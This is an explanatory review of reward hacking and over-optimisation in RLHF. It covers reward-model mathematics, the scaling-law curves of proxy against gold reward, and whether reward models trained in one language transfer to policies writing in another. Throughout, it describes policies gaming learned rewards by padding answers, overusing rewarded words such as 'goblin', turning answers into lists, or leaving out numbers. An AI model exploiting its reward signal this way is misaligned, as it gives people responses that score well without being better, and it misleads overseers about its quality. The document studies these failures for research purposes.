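# Cross-lingual generalisation and reward hacking in reward-model-based language model alignment

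## Reward models and the question of a shared language

Aligning a language model means adjusting it so that it behaves as the people who build and use it intend. The best-established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to give responses a numerical score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy, because it can be seen as a rule for producing a response to any prompt. Developers have collected most of the judgements behind reward models in English, although people use language models in many languages. One inexpensive remedy is to use a reward model trained on judgements in one language to align a policy that writes in another. This often works, but researchers have given conflicting accounts of how the change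 of language affects the weak points of the reward.

A language model needs this kind of adjustment because its first training, on huge amounts of text, teaches it only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a large model that had only this first training the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model of the same size that had also been through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences.

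### The three stages

The usual recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training then makes those responses more probable. The result is a competent but unpolished policy, written $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

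Reward modelling comes next. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs in which one response beat another. To turn such pairs into a score, developers use a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength $p$, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, the formula becomes

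$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers the first response to the second, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then minimises the loss

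$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

in which $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. The loss is small when the winner has a clear lead and large when the reward model has the two in the wrong order. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 from a Spanish reward model and a score of 3 from an English one therefore need not mean the same thing, and comparing the two models takes some outside measure of quality.

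Some datasets hold no pairs. Raters look at one response at a time and mark it good or bad, and the reward model becomes an ordinary classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,z)}\Big[z \log \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) + (1-z)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r(x,y))\big)\Big].$$

The label $z$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, so only one of the two terms applies to each example. That term pushes the score up for a good response and down for a bad one. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments raised the question of a shared language, used this pointwise loss for summaries and the pairwise loss for dialogue.

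In the last stage, reward optimisation, developers put the score to use. The simpler way leaves the policy's parameters alone. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ responses from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Increasing the number of responses, $n$, selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

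Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy, now written $\pi_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually one by the name of PPO) shifts the parameters towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

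The bracket after $\beta$ compares how probable the response is now with how probable it was under the starting policy, as a difference in logarithms. Its average over the new policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and is zero when the two policies behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. If a response has become ten times as probable, the difference in logarithms is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is largest for text that the starting policy would almost never have written. Picking the top response in best-of-$n$ also changes the distribution of outputs, so researchers can compute its KL divergence too and use it to compare the two methods.

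OpenAI's contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a checker confirms, for example, that a mathematical answer is right. Reward models are still used where quality depends on style and preference, which such a checker cannot verify.

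### Proxy and gold

A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferred response 72.4% of the time for contractors who had supplied the training data and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. Part of this error reflects disagreement among people, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the learned score being optimised, from the gold reward, the better measure of quality that the proxy approximates. In practice the gold reward may come from new human judgements or a stronger model, and both can be wrong.

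Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the reward rather than through better responses. The most common form is padding. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this association, and optimisation then produces answers full of repetition and empty phrases, which score well without giving the reader more information.

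Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. For example, a policy might be trained to write summaries using a reward model that gives longer summaries higher scores. At first the longer summaries include important facts that the short ones left out, and both rewards rise. Once there are no important facts left to add, the summaries begin to repeat themselves, and readers like them less although the score keeps rising. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high scores even for its responses to new prompts, but the score is a poor measure of their quality. How soon the two rewards diverge depends on the reward model and on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and researchers have fitted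 this relation with simple curves called scaling laws.

Researchers often use "reward hacking" and "reward over-optimisation" almost interchangeably. Distinguishing them is useful when languages differ, because an experimenter can see output quality fall without knowing which flaw in the reward model is responsible, or find a flaw that the policy has not yet exploited enough to do harm.

The reward model flaws that matter most here are lexical shortcuts, in which the model relies on particular words that go with good ratings in its training data but do not make a response good. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, a reward model may come to score "you're right that" highly whatever follows it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2%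 of the datasets in the company's audit, that signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit also spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI does not say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on human judgements, so the episode shows how a word-level bias in a reward can affect a policy, but not how often human preference data create such a bias.

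There is more direct evidence for reward models themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested whether ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. All ten did for a prompt about the "best" thing, and seven did for one about the "worst" thing. A word's frequency has no obvious bearing on whether it makes a good answer. The paper suggests that the bias comes from pretraining, which happens before any training on preferences.

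### Scoring a language without ratings in it

That first training also makes it possible to use a reward model outside its own language. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from text in many languages and add a small output layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. They then train the whole model on preferences in one language, the source language. If the network represents a clear, accurate Spanish summary in much the same way as a clear, accurate English one, an output layer that has learned to score the English summary highly will tend to score the Spanish one highly too, even though no one has rated any Spanish text. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where "zero-shot" means that the model has had no training examples of the task in the new language. They had observed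 it in many other tasks before anyone tried it with reward models.

For a reward model to work in a new language, the underlying model must represent that language well, and quality must mean roughly the same thing in both languages. Wu and colleagues consider the second condition an undemanding assumption for most purposes, since a good English text is usually still good in Spanish translation, but they expect it to fail where a task depends on culture. The first condition is less certain. *Relic* (2025), a study of reward models for Indian languages, attributes successful transfer to the multilingual knowledge in the underlying models, but finds that reward models trained on languages with plentiful data are often unreliable on Indian languages with little data. *mR3* (2025), which presents a family of multilingual reward models, reports that existing ones still do worse outside English.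 Transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and success with Spanish or German does not guarantee success with a language that is rare in the training text.

Developers put up with these losses because collecting comparisons in each language is expensive. Plain text is available in many languages, but someone has to pay or persuade people to compare two responses to the same prompt. The dataset behind InstructGPT was over 96% English. OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, is multilingual by design, but Wu and colleagues used only its English, Spanish and Russian data because many of its other languages had too little. One round of collection is also not enough, since developers should ideally gather new judgements from time to time to keep over-optimisation in check. The shortage persists. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field,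 describes methods designed to work without preference pairs in each language, and it counts Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, among the varieties for which such pairs are hard to collect.

A developer without ratings in the target language, the language the policy will write in, has two main ways to use ratings from another language, the source language. The first, translate-train, is to translate the preference data into the target language and train a new reward model on the translation. This introduces translation errors and requires a separate reward model for each target language. The second is to apply the source-language reward model directly to the policy's responses, so that one reward model can serve many target languages. This second approach is called different-language alignment, to distinguish it from same-language alignment, in which the source and target languages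 are the same.

### The question

Wu and colleagues found that different-language alignment sometimes gave better results than same-language alignment, although one would expect it to do worse. This raises the question of whether a reward model is easier to hack when the policy writes in the reward model's own language. The answer may depend on the kind of flaw. Padding can raise the reward in any language, but a bonus for the word "goblin" raises it only when the policy writes "goblin", unless the underlying multilingual network extends the bonus to the Spanish word. A reward model may also have flaws in a foreign language that it does not have in its own, because its training included no judgements in that language to correct them.

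There are three possible views of how a language mismatch affects the reward. It may protect the reward, because the policy seldom writes the words on which the reward model's shortcuts depend. It may make no difference in itself, in which case a foreign-language reward model that gives better results is a better reward model. Or it may weaken the reward, because a reward model makes more mistakes in a language for which it has no ratings, and optimisation will exploit those mistakes.

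## How over-optimisation against a learned reward is measured

To detect over-optimisation, an experimenter has to measure both the proxy and the gold reward at many stages of the optimisation, since the gold reward may have risen and fallen before the end. This soon becomes expensive with human judges. If raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses at each of two stages, and both win rates are near 50%, the difference between the measured win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A real fall of three points could therefore easily be mistaken for chance variation.

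### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold standard, treating its score as true quality. A policy generated pairs of responses, and they labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

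The gold model supplies the labels, so any gap between the gold and proxy scores comes from what the proxy did not learn. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which made scores comparable across models. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among the sampled answers. From ten samples it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer has a higher gold score than the correct answer, so even the gold model is a rough measure of quality. Scores on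 single prompts are also erratic, and the gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

### The fitted curves and their turning points

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes to a policy the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the averages well, one for each method:

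$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement.

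The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$\frac{dR_{\text{bon}}}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A plot caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum gold score, but by the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the product rule adds a term:

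$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\Big), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the peak is at $d \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

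Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

If the proxy is true quality plus independent random noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. Under these assumptions, quality still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly, and Gao and colleagues interpret a low $\alpha$ as a sign of this effect. Such noise alone does not explain a decline in quality. They think the decline comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as much longer answers, and they attribute $\beta$ mostly to the proxy's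 failures on these responses.

Changing the language could affect either coefficient. Noisier scores in a foreign language would lower $\alpha$. $\beta$ would fall if the policy could no longer use a shortcut, and rise if the reward model made new mistakes on unfamiliar text.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results and could withstand more optimisation. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results, but going over the same comparisons four times did not.

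Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it also held across languages, measuring each reward model's held-out loss would help considerably to predict which one a policy could safely optimise.

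Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, because the policy ended at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

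They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning increased the KL divergence much more than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A cross-lingual experiment should therefore only compare results obtained with the same method.

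Wang and colleagues still treat these curves as the standard account of over-optimisation in their 2026 survey. Researchers continue to plot quality against distance, but they have corrected or replaced much of what went into the original curves.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from a formula that was already in use. One can derive it by ranking each possible response by the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. Call this share $u$. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

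$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. In its counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 64$, the error is below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

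For $n = 64$ the bound is $\log 64 - 63/64 = 4.159 - 0.984 \approx 3.17$ nats, so $d$ is about 1.78. The table below compares this with other values of $n$. Its last column uses the best-of-$n$ formula with invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which put the peak at $d = 2.5$.

| Samples, $n$ | KL bound (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
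| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, an experiment that stopped at $n = 64$ would miss the decline, because the gold reward keeps rising until about $n = 1{,}400$. Even an experiment that tested only $n = 64$ and $n = 60{,}000$ would show a slight improvement. Many experiments stop early. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), for example, sampled at most 64 summaries per prompt in *Helping or Herding?*. Similarly, the KL values measured in a cross-lingual study mean little without a rough idea of where the gold reward peaks.

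A short test can also rank two reward models in the wrong order. A second invented reward model, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.15$, has a gain of 1.13 at $n = 64$, slightly below the first model's 1.15. The curves cross at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and the second model reaches a higher peak, 1.35 against 1.25. If one were a Spanish reward model and the other an English one, a single result at $n = 64$ would show which led to better responses at that point, but not which was harder to hack.

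Win rates also need careful interpretation. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ responses beats a fresh response from the starting policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 98.5% for $n = 64$. A proxy judging its own selections would come close to that figure when ties are rare. If the win rate under an outside judge is only 65%, much of the improvement measured by the proxy has not carried over. However, a single win rate is not enough to distinguish random error in the proxy from the start of a decline in quality.

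### Optimisation without a separate reward model

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the policy on preference pairs without a reward model, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The trained policy has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable a response is under it than under the starting policy.

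Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty. They had no gold reward model, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. This win rate generally rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

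The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. So there is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but much weaker evidence for either formula.

In direct alignment, the smallest model over-optimised most. A single network acts as both policy and reward model, so a larger one improves both at once. The finding therefore need not contradict the earlier result on policy size, and it agrees with the benefit that Gao and colleagues saw from larger proxies. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it came entirely from differences in model size. Held-out accuracy may be a better predictor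 of win rate for separate reward models, but this needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to how little the preference data cover. For example, a prompt may have three possible responses, where two raters disagree about which of the first two is better and nobody has compared the third with anything. The DPO loss is lowest when the probabilities of the first two have changed by the same factor. It does not depend on the probability of the third, so training may move nearly all the probability to a response that no one has judged.

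### Preference data and the safe budget

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. A developer has $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by at most $K$ nats. The average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

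$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. The term in $K$ arises because moving a policy by $K$ nats is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ random responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. The other term reflects what the developer can know from $M$ comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound, and continuing to optimise the policy against its proxy may make it worse.

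The safe KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats, and increasing it tenfold adds about 2.3. Since best-of-$n$ uses roughly $\log n - 1$ nats, twice as many comparisons would justify sampling about twice as many responses. These figures come from the upper bound. The procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct to approach that bound guarantees a gain that depends on $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, so the exact budget is less certain than its logarithmic growth.

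The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the measure was the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. With noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), and the data could not distinguish the two. Drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores reversed about a third of them and made the fits somewhat looser, at around 95% to 96%.

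These experiments support the predicted height of the peak but do not directly test the rule for the safe budget, which concerns the distance at which the peak occurs. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and some of the benefit of larger datasets may come from their wider range of prompts. All the prompts were in English, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Their result is still a reason to match the amount of data when comparing languages, because an English reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons as a Spanish one should allow more optimisation even if language itself makes no difference.

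### What can stand in for the gold reward

All these curves depend on the measure of quality on the vertical axis. A larger reward model costs little to run and always gives the same response the same score, so it can be used to score tens of thousands of samples. But it measures agreement with another model. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold labels may differ from what people want, and that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. A prompted language model, such as GPT-4, has the advantage that it did not learn from the same preference data as the proxy, but it has its own biases, which may vary with the language of the response. Human judgements are closest to the real target, but they are expensive, and raters disagree and sometimes choose a response that only looks right.

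An evaluator is most misleading when it shares the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy's score is $q + s + a$ and the evaluator's is $q + s + b$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is their shared error, and $a$ and $b$ are their separate errors. If $q$, $s$ and $a$ are independent and vary equally, and optimisation selects responses that score three points above average on the proxy, each component contributes one point on average. True quality then rises by one point, but the evaluator's score rises by two. If further optimisation lowers quality by half a point and raises the shared error by one point, the evaluator's score rises by another half point even though the responses have become worse.

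Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model can understate over-optimisation when it shares a pretraining run or preference data with the reward model being optimised. They pretrained five copies of the same language model, which differed only in the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data. When the researchers selected responses with one reward model and scored them with the others, reward models from a different pretraining run gave clearly lower scores than those from the same run. They also evaluated policies trained by reinforcement learning. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data showed less over-optimisation than PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data.

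One possible defence is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, so that a response has to do well on all of them, and experiments with a gold reward model have given encouraging results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no decline in gold reward under best-of-$n$ when responses were scored by the lowest reward in the ensemble, or with a penalty for disagreement. Plain averaging still led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward under reinforcement learning with a different family of models, and reduced the decline by using a single network with three output layers.

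Using human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion about ensembles. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but some forms of reward hacking affected every member. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, and those rewarded for factual accuracy left out numbers. The source of the labels may partly explain why the conclusions differ. If a gold model supplies the labels, any bias in them counts as quality by definition, whereas with human labels, a bias that every reward model learns from the raters can show up as a flaw.

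Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far averaging can help. If each of $J$ judges has an error of variance $v$, and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$v\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below half. In one test, four real judges were worth only about one and a half independent ones. Agreement among the judges does not reveal shared error, because adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Separating quality from shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality.

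The outside measure has to be a good one, because noise in it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, with each judge appearing to be wrong by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Their experiments used small models and covered only English. But when evaluators disagree this much on open-ended writing, a reward model could appear over-optimised according to one and still improving according to the other.

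## The view that a language mismatch protects the reward

Wu and colleagues proposed the protection view to explain why a foreign reward model sometimes gave better results than the native one, which is trained on ratings in the policy's own language. On this view, the policy seldom writes the words that a foreign reward model scores too highly, so the mismatch acts as regularisation, meaning that it stops the policy from fitting the flaws in its training signal too closely.

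### The experiments

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues used Seahorse, a dataset of human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Raters answered six questions about each summary, and the reward models learned from the answers to the last question, which covers the other five. The training data had about 14,000 ratings in English and between 7,700 and 8,700 in each of the other languages. The base model was mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on articles and summaries in each language, then trained the reward models from the fine-tuned versions.

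The dialogue data came from OpenAssistant, with about 22,000 comparisons in English, 13,700 in Spanish and only 2,600 in Russian. The base model for this task was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family.

They paired every reward model with every policy, giving six native and 30 foreign pairings for summarisation, and three native and six foreign ones for dialogue. For a given target language the starting policy stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the reward model. But the reward models differ in more than language, because different people rated different summaries, and in different numbers. The native reward model also appears to have started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, unlike the foreign ones.

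Wu and colleagues ran both best-of-64 and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, on each pairing. In summarisation, PPO ran for 3,000 steps, but the policy stayed fixed for the first 2,000 while a second network learned to predict the rewards. The strength of the KL penalty is uncertain, because the published paper gives $\beta = 0.1$ while their April 2024 preprint gives 0.01 with the same results. In dialogue, PPO had little effect, as OpenAssistant's creators had already found, so the dialogue results rely on best-of-64.

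Two large language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, compared each aligned policy's responses with those of the unaligned policy, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The target-language reward model was another evaluator. Native or advanced speakers also judged responses in English and Spanish, with 250 items per pairing for PPO and 100 for best-of-64.

### What the language model judges preferred

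The table gives win rates for best-of-64 summarisation, as judged by PaLM-2-L. Each column compares six reward models on one policy, with the native reward model in bold.

| Reward model | German policy | English policy | Spanish policy | Russian policy | Turkish policy | Vietnamese policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German | **52.3** | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | **55.5** | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
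| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | **62.4** | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | **63.6** | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | **60.4** | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | **58.0** |

Only four of the 30 foreign pairings fall below 50%, so a foreign reward model nearly always helped. It also beat the native one in 17 pairings. All five foreign reward models did so for the Russian policy, and none did for the English policy.

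GPT-4 put the foreign reward model ahead in 16 of the 30 pairings. The other judge, PaLM-2-L, agreed on 12 of these, nine of which involve the English or the Turkish reward model. Under PPO the counts were 16 for PaLM-2-L and 13 for GPT-4, with 11 in common. If language made no difference and the reward models were equally good, the expected count would be about 15. The counts therefore show that native reward models had no general advantage, which is surprising, but they do not show that foreign ones had an advantage.

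In best-of-64 dialogue judged by PaLM-2-L, the English reward model gave the highest win rate for all three policies. For the Spanish policy, the win rate was 65.0% with the English reward model and 62.4% with the Spanish one. The Russian reward model, which was trained on the fewest comparisons, gave the lowest win rate for every policy, including the Russian one.

The confidence intervals around these figures are narrow because the judges compared many responses, but they account only for the choice of test items. There was only one reward model per language and task, so a second training run might have changed some of the rankings. The intervals also don't account for a judge's own preferences, which would affect every item in the same way.

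### What people preferred

The highest human win rate that Wu and colleagues report comes from using a Spanish reward model for English dialogue. People preferred the aligned response 71.4% of the time with that model and 67.6% with the English one. Each figure rests on 100 items, so a simple binomial calculation gives 95% intervals of about 63% to 80% and 58% to 77%. The gap of 3.8 points has an interval from about −9 to +17, assuming the two samples are independent. Detecting a real gap of that size four times out of five would have required about 2,300 items for each reward model.

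For Spanish dialogue, people preferred the Spanish reward model's choices, at 56.4% against 52.0% for the English model's. They therefore ranked the Spanish reward model first for both policies, while PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 ranked the English one first for both. Neither ranking suggests that a mismatch matters, because in each case the same reward model wins whether or not its language matches the policy's.

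In best-of-64 summarisation, three of the ten foreign pairings that people judged beat the native one, by at most 1.7 points. For Spanish summaries, the native reward model beat all five foreign ones. The PPO results were more favourable to the protection view, with eight of ten foreign pairings ahead. The largest gap was in English, where the policy trained with the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 66.2%, compared with 61.4% for the English one. Even with 250 items each, the interval for this gap runs from about −4 to +13 points. The eight leads are also not independent, because all ten comparisons use one of two native figures, 61.4% for English and 62.7% for Spanish. If chance made those two figures a little low, most of the foreign reward models would look better at once.

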